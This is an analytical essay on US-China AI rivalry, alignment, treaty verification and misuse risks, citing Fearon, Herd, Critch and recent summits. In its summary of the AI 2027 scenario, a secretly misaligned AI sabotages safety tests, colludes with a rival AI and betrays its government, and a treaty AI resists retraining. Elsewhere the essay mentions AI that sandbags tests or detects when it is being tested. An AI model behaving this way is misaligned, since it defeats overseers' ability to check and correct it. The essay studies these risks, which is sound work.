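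The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. China would start a crash programme as soon as it found out. The United States could sabotage that programme by hacking, bomb it, share its AI to persuade China to stop, or let China catch up while enjoying a year of rapid growth. Gwern thinks that anyone who wants to race should say which of these they expect and why. Asking the AGI for a better idea doesn't count as a plan, because the government may be unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

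Gwern compares this with the atomic bomb. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the bomb, advocated attacking Moscow before the Soviet Union could catch up. Gwern thinks an attack might have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. The United States therefore had a monopoly that it was unwilling to make permanent, and it had given its rival a strong reason to build its own bomb.

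This is a good objection to racing for AGI if the lead is short and progress is slow. It is weaker if the leader's AI becomes vastly superhuman within that year, because the leader might then be able to stop its rival without a war. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* made a related point in reply to Herd's fear that whoever attacked first would win. The commenter argued that if an attack could succeed that easily, the first state with superintelligence should also be able to prevent others from building it. Herd replied that this could still be difficult and bloody, and that the most ruthless actor might be the first to try.

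But a rival can't count on the winner being hesitant. Governments decide whether to race based on how valuable they think winning would be, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Showing governments that a lead would be worth little might slow the race even if alignment were solved, but the evidence so far is too mixed to show this.

### What if alignment only looks solved?

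States might race because they mistakenly believe alignment is solved. Suppose a new method cuts the risk from 20% to 12%, but both governments think the risk is now 2%. With W at 100 and D at 900, each thinks it would gain 80 points by building alone, so both race. At the actual risk of 12%, each can expect to lose 108 points.

If the states were already racing, the method still helps, because it cuts the risk from 20% to 12%. If they were holding back, it raises the risk from zero to 12%. The method is worth having only if restraint had less than a 40% chance of holding. For a real solution that cut the risk to 1%, that threshold would be 95%.

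One government's mistaken belief that the method works well enough could start a race, because the less worried government again decides the outcome for both. Its rival would race too, despite knowing that the belief is wrong.

Governments would probably be unsure whether a method worked. Suppose the risk is 1% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. A government that is 95% sure of the method faces an overall risk of about 3.5%, nearly three-quarters of it from the chance that the method has failed. It builds, because that risk is below the 10% threshold. A government that is 80% sure faces a risk of 10.8% and would join a pause. The decision changes at about 82% confidence, and probably no one could judge an untested method that precisely.

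More competitors mean more chances for one to wrongly conclude that a failed method works. If each has a 10% chance of making this mistake, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two competitors and 41% with five. Sharing evidence about failures would reduce this danger. If the competitors all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to make the mistake together. Adding competitors then wouldn't raise the chance of a mistake much, but one bad test could mislead them all.

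Competition also makes a government fear waiting for better evidence more than building too soon. It can see a rival gaining on it, but it may see nothing wrong with its own system until it has lost control, especially if the system can tell when people are testing it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

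A rival government would find it especially hard to check a claim that someone had solved alignment. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it tried to work out how fast the company was progressing, but much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. It is much harder to tell whether a superintelligence will keep pursuing its makers' goals, and a foreign government would have to do so with far less access.

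## Could aligned AI help states keep agreements?

If states could find a way to check each other's systems, they might use aligned AI to make agreements they can't make now. This is the best reason to think that solving alignment would make agreement easier.

### Why states miss good bargains

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

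States sometimes fight because each knows things that the other doesn't and has reason to lie about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. If Russia put its chance at 95%, it would want at least $75 of the $100 and Japan would want at least $30, so no split would satisfy both. Japan couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing its war plan might have made the plan fail.

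States may also fight because they can't bind themselves to a deal, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust a truce because there is no sheriff to enforce it.

A state that is growing stronger also gains from being able to bind itself. Suppose one of the two states will have much better AI next year, which will raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%. Fighting will then be worth nothing to the weaker state, so the stronger one can demand the whole $100. The weaker state would rather fight now, while fighting is still worth $30. If the stronger state could make an unbreakable promise to leave its rival $40, it would keep $60, twice what it would get from a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies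 Fearon's account to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and finds commitment problems the more worrying of the two causes.

Fearon is less worried about trust dilemmas, because he thinks two states could easily solve one by talking if coordination were their only problem. On that view, states that both knew the risk of losing control was high wouldn't need AI to help them refrain. An agreement to share is harder to keep, because a state may gain by breaking it even if it trusts the other to comply.

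### Sharing information without giving away secrets

Rendall and colleagues list better monitoring of arms control among the ways advanced AI could promote peace. Inspections help states trust each other, but an inspector in a military data centre could also learn things that help the inspector's own government. Two states could instead send in an AI that both had examined. It would have access to everything and report only whether the state was complying, and the states would then erase it. But even short reports reveal something. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million, so the states would also have to agree on which questions the AI could answer.

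A similar arrangement might have helped Russia and Japan. Each could have given its war plans to the AI, which would have published only the odds. A state with hidden strengths would have reason to take part, and a state that was bluffing might give itself away by refusing.

Better forecasts might help even if neither state had secrets. When an opponent refuses to back down, leaders who suspect it has hidden strengths should become less confident of winning, but Fearon knows of no clear case in which they did. He suggests that leaders may disagree about the odds mainly because war is so complex and hard to predict. In that case, an AI that predicted wars better could bring their estimates closer together, provided both sides believed it.

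Forecasts would be less reliable for a war involving superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that people can count missiles but not AI capabilities, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its computers. Even accurate forecasts would not solve a commitment problem. In the example of the rising state, both sides agree on the odds this year and next, and the weaker one fights because of them. If an AI convinced it earlier that its rival was about to pull ahead, the war might start sooner.

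### An AI that enforces the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a state relied on such agents for its research and armed forces, a leader who wanted to break the treaty would have to find people to do the work or build other agents in secret. The other state would still need a way to check that these agents had the restriction and that no agents without it existed.

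Kokotajlo's team imagined a stronger version in *AI 2027*. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China agree in the summer of 2028 to design a new AI together, called Consensus-1. Its overriding goal is to enforce their treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two countries also design chips that can run only this AI, and they replace the old chips in their data centres at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the computing power in both countries runs Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win something like a civil war against the AI at home.

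This gives the two states an enforcer that neither can dismiss, but it turns out badly for China's rulers. Their own AI, DeepCent-2, is secretly misaligned and betrays China in a private deal with the American AI, in return for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty that the Chinese leaders think they have signed is a decoy, and Consensus-1 enforces the private deal instead. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government.

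The American diplomats had warned China's leaders that DeepCent-2 was misaligned and offered to prove it if they could examine the model, but the leaders suspected a trick. The Americans then proposed tests that China could run itself. China used older AI models to build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passed. The Americans suggested that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the tests, since it was effectively in charge of security at the data centres.

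The scenario is fiction, and its writers think this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, but the difficulty it describes is real. To judge a joint AI smarter than any human expert, a government would probably need help from an AI it already trusted, so it isn't enough for one country to solve alignment.

### Hidden loyalties

Even if both countries had aligned AI, each might fear that the other had given the joint system a hidden loyalty, so that it would serve one side when it mattered. This is harder to rule out than an ordinary alignment failure. Besides the mistakes that a laboratory mostly looks for in its own AI, a government checking a joint AI must look for a loyalty that skilled people may have designed to pass its tests, and that might have no effect until a war began. An AI with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to any successor it helped build.

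Suppose two states are dividing $100. Each could get $30 by fighting now, and would get nothing under a treaty if the joint AI were secretly loyal to its rival. A treaty that offers a state $40 is worth signing only if that state puts the chance of a hidden loyalty below 25%. The rival could make up for some distrust with a better offer. But if each side puts the chance that the other has cheated at 40%, each needs $50, which uses up the whole $100. If they are any more suspicious than that, no treaty will satisfy both, even if the AI is neutral.

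The chips could be as hard to check as the software. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. States could destroy a random sample to inspect it. If 1% of the chips contained a hidden change, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only one in 100,000 did, the same sample would miss them more than 99% of the time. Harack and colleagues think rivals could make simpler, older chips together, but they regard jointly making or verifying the most advanced chips as an open problem. An AI able to police two superpowers would presumably need the most advanced chips.

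### Before one side can win

In the earlier example, the rising state offers $40 because its rival can still fight on equal terms. A year later the rising state could take everything, so it would have no reason to promise a generous share, even if it could make the promise unbreakable. The treaty in *AI 2027* comes while the two countries are still fairly close in AI capability. The American company has given up its lead by going back to fix alignment, and in early 2028 its AI multiplies the speed of research by 200, compared with 150 for its Chinese rival.

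An AI that both sides trusted to enforce a treaty would probably arrive at about the time when one side might be pulling ahead. Replacing the chips takes several months in the scenario, and a real leader might be able to win in that time. States could gain time by agreeing to slow down first, but they would have to keep that agreement without the AI's help. The two governments in the scenario consider such an agreement in December 2027. They do nothing, because neither wants to appear to be giving in and neither is convinced that the monitoring technology would catch the other cheating.

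### Would abundance make sharing easier?

If superintelligence made the world vastly richer, a state might prefer a safe share to a gamble on getting everything. Rendall and colleagues think scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, though they also cite doubts that AI can end scarcity.

How strong this argument is depends on how much a state values getting more when it already has plenty. Suppose that a state values every tenfold increase in its wealth equally, and that losing a contest would leave it no richer than it is today. It would gamble on winning everything only if its chance of success were above these levels:

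| Total to divide, compared with the state's wealth today | Instead of half | Instead of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 0% |
| 1,000 times | 90% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 times | 95% | 83% |

If states had a millionfold gain to divide, even one that expected an 80% chance of winning a war would settle for a tenth of the gain. The losses from fighting and the risk of being conquered would make it even more willing to settle.

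But if a state valued every extra unit of wealth equally, growth would hardly help. With a very large total, the state would gamble on winning everything rather than accept half whenever its chance of winning was above about 50%, and rather than accept a tenth whenever its chance was above about 10%. A government that wanted to feed and house its people would have little use for the second half of such a fortune, but one that wanted to settle as much of the universe as possible might want all of it.

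Abundance also does little to satisfy a state that cares mainly about its position relative to its rival. A country with a tenth of a vast fortune is rich, but a rival with the other nine-tenths could probably conquer it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar objection to relying on shared danger. Two countries can both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about which of them should keep the lead.

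States might also want something that they can't divide, however rich they are. Fearon's example is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He thinks such disputes rarely rule out a bargain, because states can pay each other in other ways or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. Two states could toss a coin for the throne, but the loser might fight anyway. An AI that could enforce the result would help. It would also help states divide wealth, because accepting a tenth of a fortune is worthwhile only if the other side can't seize it later.

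### Terms nobody can change

Consensus-1 can hold both countries to their treaty because neither can retrain it, but this also means they can't correct it if they discover a mistake. If its designers' alignment method is flawed, they will have caused the loss of control they were trying to prevent.

The treaty's terms might also become outdated. Suppose a treaty limits how much computing power each country can use for training, and developers then learn to build the same systems with a hundredth as much. An AI that stuck to the wording would enforce a useless limit. If the designers instead told it to follow the treaty's purpose, both governments would depend on its judgement about what they had meant.

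The treaty could let the two governments change its terms together and still stop either from cheating alone. That seems much safer than terms that nobody can change, but it protects only the governments that sign. They could use the treaty to divide up weaker countries, or to keep themselves in power against their own people's wishes.

Rendall and colleagues note that unbreakable commitments can also support threats. In the $100 example with equal odds, a state could build an AI that nobody could call off and that would start a war unless the state received $65. Its rival would do better to accept the remaining $35 than to fight, which would be worth only $30 to it. If both states did this at once, they would have committed themselves to a war that neither wanted.

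### What states can check without aligned AI

States can already verify some agreements, and could verify others with ordinary technology. Harack and colleagues judge several kinds on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that AI software may improve quickly:

| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
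|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Satellites and spies can show roughly how many data centres a country has and how much electricity they use, but not what they compute. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check this without exposing the country's secrets. Hardware in its data centres would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data in each computation. The code wouldn't reveal the data, but it would make any change to the data detectable. The country would later send the data to a neutral data centre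 that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code, run the other side's secret tests on it and release only the results.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Special devices in the data centre's network could also produce them, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them within months. New features on the AI chips would take several years to spread.

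States don't need an aligned AI to check how much computing power a training run used, because ordinary software can do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on limits of this kind. Testing whether a finished system is dangerous is harder, because the system might deliberately do badly on the tests. An aligned AI might help with that testing, or with judging whether a project with an innocent description was really an attempt to build superintelligence.

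Kokotajlo's own proposal, a deal between the United States and China called Plan A, also starts before anyone has solved alignment. According to the summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. The verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a secret project with 1% of the world's supply would need a century to do what the whole supply could do in a year. If better software made its chips 20 times as productive, it would need only five years. An agreement based on counting chips could therefore gain a lot of time, but it would have to become stricter as software improved.

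Plan A is also meant to make leaving the deal less tempting. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built since it began would have to be destroyed, so that nobody resumed the race with more computing power than they had before the deal. But a state that had just abandoned the deal would have little reason to destroy its own data centres. The plan would work better if each side could destroy the other's, though perhaps neither would welcome that.

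Plan A would have companies publish their AI research, which would let China catch up. Friedman argues that this would make the deal attractive to Beijing and probably unacceptable to Washington, while a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Fearon's account gives the leading state one reason to accept, which is that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%.

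Even if states adopted such a plan, counting chips would not be enough once they had aligned superintelligence. An agreement to share would also have to cover what each state did with its systems, including in its armed forces, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain weak. A trusted AI inspector would therefore be most needed inside the armed forces, where states would be least willing to allow one.

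## What harm could rivalry do if every system obeyed its makers?

Even if alignment worked perfectly, people could use AI to harm each other. States might go to war over it. Whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence might seize power, and as such systems spread, someone might order a devastating attack. People might also lose influence gradually, as competition pushed them to leave more decisions to machines. Of these dangers, only war requires rival states. Companies or individuals could cause the others, though rivalry between states could make them harder to prevent.

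### War

States have sometimes started wars because they feared that a rival was about to pull far ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme for this reason. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. Bombing the data centres might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless computing.

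These doubts would matter less if a state could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. A government that takes warnings about superintelligence seriously may be more careful with its own AI, but it also has more reason to attack its rival's.

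Solving alignment could make an attack less tempting. In the earlier example, a state loses 100 points if its rival wins with an aligned system and 900 if anyone loses control. The state therefore loses 260 points on average if its rival builds alone with a 20% risk of losing control, and 100 if the rival has no such risk. Suppose that bombing the project has an even chance of stopping it, but also a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war in which the attacker loses another 900. On average, the state gains 40 points by attacking the riskier project and loses 40 by attacking the safe one. However, a rival that trusts its own AI is also more likely to build it, so the state might face this decision more often.

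A war could also start without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China. An AI race would give both countries more to gain or lose in any crisis there.

#### Automated escalation

Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which might tempt some to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues think the idea might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

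An AI that shared its makers' goals could still judge a situation badly. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to assume its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also deceive the AI. AI might make better decisions than frightened people do, but nobody can test this beforehand in a real nuclear crisis.

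Keeping a person in charge of launching weapons might not help much. AI researcher Andrew Critch describes two versions of a "Flash War" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In both, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and one system wrongly reports an attack. The system retaliates automatically in one version and misinforms the people whose job is to retaliate in the other, and everyone dies in both. A person is a safeguard only if they have enough time to doubt the report and another way to check it.

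Critch blames the threats of annihilation as well as the faulty system. More reliable sensors would make false alarms rarer, but false alarms are so dangerous only because both countries have promised to respond with everything they have. Slower procedures and less mutual suspicion would therefore help even if the technology stayed the same.

#### Misjudging who is stronger

Two states may both expect to win a war because neither can measure the other's AI. Rendall and colleagues add that current tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so a state may not even know how good its own systems are. In a crisis, leaders would also have to deal with large amounts of AI-generated information, some of it perhaps false and planted by a third country.

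Such mistakes could cause a war even if superintelligence gave neither side a real military advantage. Leaders who wrongly believed that the other side could destroy their own country's missiles might launch them first. Better inspections and weapons that would clearly survive a first strike could both reduce this danger.

### Domination

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that anyone who thinks an unaligned AI could overpower humanity should think the same of people who control an equally powerful aligned one. Those people could take over secretly, or use the AI to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. Alignment makes this possible, because nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI that doesn't pursue the goals they give it.

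The victims could be foreigners or the winner's own citizens. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. Other countries' nuclear weapons might limit what such a dictator could do abroad, but they wouldn't protect Americans.

AI could replace the human enforcers that repression has always needed, and it could also make rulers less dependent on taxpayers and workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments living on oil revenue already need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

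One way to prevent this is to align AI with everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AI which gave weight to everyone's interests wouldn't help a few people dominate the rest. Companies already train their models to refuse some harmful requests, including from the companies themselves. But they also know how to train the refusals away, and a government could force them to do it. This requires only access to the system and the skill to retrain it, so it could happen even if the AI had no misaligned goals.

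Domination is therefore less likely if others would notice, and could stop, any small group that tried to retrain the most powerful systems. International rivalry weakens this check, because a government that fears losing a race has reason to put its best AI in a secret project, where fewer people can object to how their leaders use it. But a company's executives could seize power with an AI they controlled even if no other country was close to building one.

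### What if many people have one?

Domination is easier when only a few people or groups control AI, but giving many people access could be worse. Seth Herd argued in 2024 that if enough people had an obedient AI system that could improve itself, the result would probably be disaster.

Herd expects AI to improve gradually, so that the first superhuman systems have no magical way to stop others from being built. Their owners would have to hack rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. They might not have the nerve to try, and the attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. If they didn't try, more and more people would get such systems.

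Herd fears that someone would eventually tell an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI could build self-replicating factories underground or in space, and develop weapons there until it had one that would win. Everyone else with such an AI would know this, so each would have a reason to attack first. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players.

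How dangerous this is depends on how many people have such systems, how long the situation lasts and how well defences work. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, and the owners decide independently. The chance of at least one successful attack is then:

| | If every attack succeeds | If defences stop 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 owners, 10 years | 5% | 0.5% |
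| 5 owners, 100 years | 39% | 5% |
| 100 owners, 10 years | 63% | 10% |
| 100 owners, 100 years | Over 99% | 63% |

One of Herd's readers doubted that attackers would have such a large advantage. The reader thought biotechnology came closest to what Herd described, and was much less convinced about other kinds of weapon. Another reader argued that more owners would mean more deterrence, since everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. But deterrence works only if the others can tell who attacked and can still respond, and Herd's attacker would stay hidden until it was ready to win outright.

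Defence is a more promising answer, but the table shows that 100 years with defences that stop 90% of attacks would be about as dangerous as 10 years without any. To keep the world safe indefinitely, defences would have to keep getting better, or the owners would have to become less inclined to attack.

The evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks easier is mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that in two early tests, people with access to a language model didn't produce significantly better plans for a biological attack than people with only the internet. They add that results from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 suggested models were becoming more useful for this. Laboratory skill and equipment are still an important barrier to making a weapon, but a superhuman AI with robots could supply the skill.

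After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world could probably survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, but didn't think this could last indefinitely unless the systems found ways to cooperate that humans hadn't thought of. Herd still hopes for the moratorium described earlier. The people enforcing it could use their obedient AI to work out how to build one that acts on good values without taking orders, and launch the new AI before somebody ruthless gained control.

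One person with a powerful enough AI could cause the disaster Herd describes, even if states weren't rivals. But probably only states could keep the number of owners small, and a government gains little by restricting AI at home if its rival lets the technology spread. Rivalry could also help, since governments that fear each other have good reason to guard their best systems. In a draft comment on American policy, posted in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd suggested that once officials see AI's importance for national security, they might even work with China to slow the spread of AI.

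### Does better alignment make misuse easier?

Someone who wants to misuse an AI needs it to follow instructions, which is also much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think several current methods reduce the risk of losing control but raise the risk of misuse.

Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Helpfulness and honesty are useful to a terrorist too, so preventing misuse depends on the training for harmlessness, which users often find ways around. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI compares the answers. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including harmful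 models.

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can also do the reverse. Researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct its goals. This lets its makers fix mistaken goals, but it also lets a thief or a dictator replace them. An AI that held firmly to its goals and resisted misuse would be much harder to steal and repurpose, but it would be dangerous if its original goals were mistaken.

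Suppose an alignment method cuts the risk of losing control from 20% to 5% and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes rises from about 78% to 86%, so the method is worth using. It would do more harm than good only if it raised the risk of misuse above about 17%. The added risk is a reason to work on preventing misuse as well, but it would justify giving up on alignment only if it were very large.

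Who has access matters as much as the method. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but changing its internal activity requires access to the model itself. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives everyone that access and lets them remove its safeguards. Publication also lets independent researchers study the model and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise AI. So a policy that reduces the danger of domination may increase the danger Herd describes.

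Some measures could reduce both misuse and loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable on unusual or deceptive inputs. They also favour independent risk assessments, customer identity checks and, above all, less racing. They describe their conclusions as speculative, partly because they examined only a few methods and researchers may soon use others. The case for slowing the race doesn't depend on which methods researchers use, since a hurried developer has less time to prevent either kind of catastrophe.

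### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control of their societies without a war, a coup or a terrorist attack. In another of Critch's stories, companies adopt AI management software, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, too fast for regulators or even their own boards to follow. Countries that regulate them strictly start to fall behind, so they loosen their rules. For years people enjoy cheap goods and generous redundancy pay. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

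Critch then changes the order in which companies automate their managers and engineers, and the story ends the same way. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system might not be enough, because competition would push another into its place. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend soon catches up. It may therefore be easier to change the whole group's plans than one person's.

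#### Is cooperation a separate problem?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that alignment seems to have failed in these stories. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would keep paying them however automated it became. Its AI chief executive would tell the board if the company was heading for disaster. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them for people as other machines worked to secure electricity for themselves.

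Christiano agreed that people would handle almost any danger better if they were better at making deals. But he thought aligned AI systems would face much the same cooperation problems that people already do. He also pointed out that the companies in the stories accept less faithful AI in return for better performance. Alignment research that improved the performance of faithful AI would make this exchange less tempting, so it would help even if competition was the underlying cause.

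Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop holding approval meetings because they slow the company down. The AI might warn that it will serve the board less well without them, and then do as it was told. Every board would prefer all companies to keep holding the meetings, but none wants to be the only one doing so. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought they broadly agreed by then, though they still differed over which kind of research would do more good.

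The AI in Critch's example is aligned by the definition used here, since it does what its board tells it. The board still gets a result it doesn't want, because supervising the AI would put the company too far behind its competitors. So Critch is right that obedient AI isn't always enough. But if supervision put companies at almost no disadvantage, they would have no reason to give it up, and Christiano thinks that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over an extremely long time.

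How much oversight slows growth makes a large difference. Suppose two companies start out equal and reinvest all their profits. One grows by 30% a year, and the other grows by 25% because its board checks important decisions. After 50 years, the first company is about seven times as large as the second. If the checks slow growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the first company ends up about 4% larger, and the second can keep its board in charge without falling far behind.

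Another reader suggested that if each company had an aligned AI, the companies might come to cooperate on their own. Each could ask its AI to design a successor better at cooperating, and would have reason to do so if it thought others might do the same. This would work only if the companies did it before giving up much of their control.

#### Could it happen to whole countries?

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to workers, which gives them money to spend and so influence over what companies produce. If AI did most of the work, this influence would shrink, even if every system followed its instructions.

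If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens, it would depend on the companies for revenue, and citizens would depend on the government for income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that protecting people's economic influence in this way could weaken their political influence. People might be rich in absolute terms but have little say in what happened to them, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably.

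One objection is that voters and shareholders would notice and object while they still had power. Aligned AI could help them, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests. But good advice may not be enough if any company or country that acts alone will fall behind.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment or a political backlash could stop the process long before people became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues have described a plausible way for people to lose influence, but they haven't shown that people would let the process continue that long.

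Even in a world with only one country, competition between companies could start this process, but the government could slow it by requiring every company to keep people in charge of important decisions. As with safety rules, rivalry between states would make such laws harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could become those in which people have the least influence, and they think limits on AI's role will need international coordination to succeed.

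## What have governments and laboratories done so far?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which gave the United States and China good reason for alarm. Their conduct since then partly tests whether fear of a shared disaster draws rivals together or distrust keeps them apart. In the first case, the two countries should have become more willing to hold back as AI grew more alarming. In the second, they should have kept competing even while admitting the danger.

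The test covers only the period before anyone solves alignment. No state has yet had an aligned superintelligence to share or keep, so what governments have done so far can't show whether agreement would be easy once one did. Statements of concern are also weak evidence, because a government that intends to race has reason to sound worried too. A government giving up something it wanted would be better evidence.

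### The September summit

Worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials had already held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks. At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

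The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the talks aren't about superintelligence in particular. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American text with the Chinese government's own, which refers only to an "AI Dialogue".

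Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

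Even so, such a channel could be useful to states that remain enemies. In the earlier example, a state expects to lose 260 points if its rival builds alone with a 20% risk of losing control. If a warning about a failed safety method cuts the rival's risk to 18%, the expected loss falls to 244. The state gains by sending the warning unless it reveals secrets worth more than 16 points. Rivals can agree to share such warnings without trusting each other much, so we can infer little from such an agreement about whether they could agree to stop building.

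Neither government agreed to slow AI development, limit training or admit inspectors. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told ABC News that the smaller steps still mattered, partly because working groups and links between the two militaries could outlast the leaders' personal friendship. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, which may do more to prevent a war over AI than the AI dialogue.

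### What happened in November?

Both governments had promised a further exchange in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a version of a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. In it, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November.

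The commentary proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each side had to report, how quickly, and what would happen if it didn't. It also called for more countries to be involved. A Californian politician suggested to the commentary's author that the state could act first if the federal government was slow.

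US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similar but looser aims in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue.

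The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is less clear whether officials also held the separate exchange. On 24 November, the Caixin opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month.

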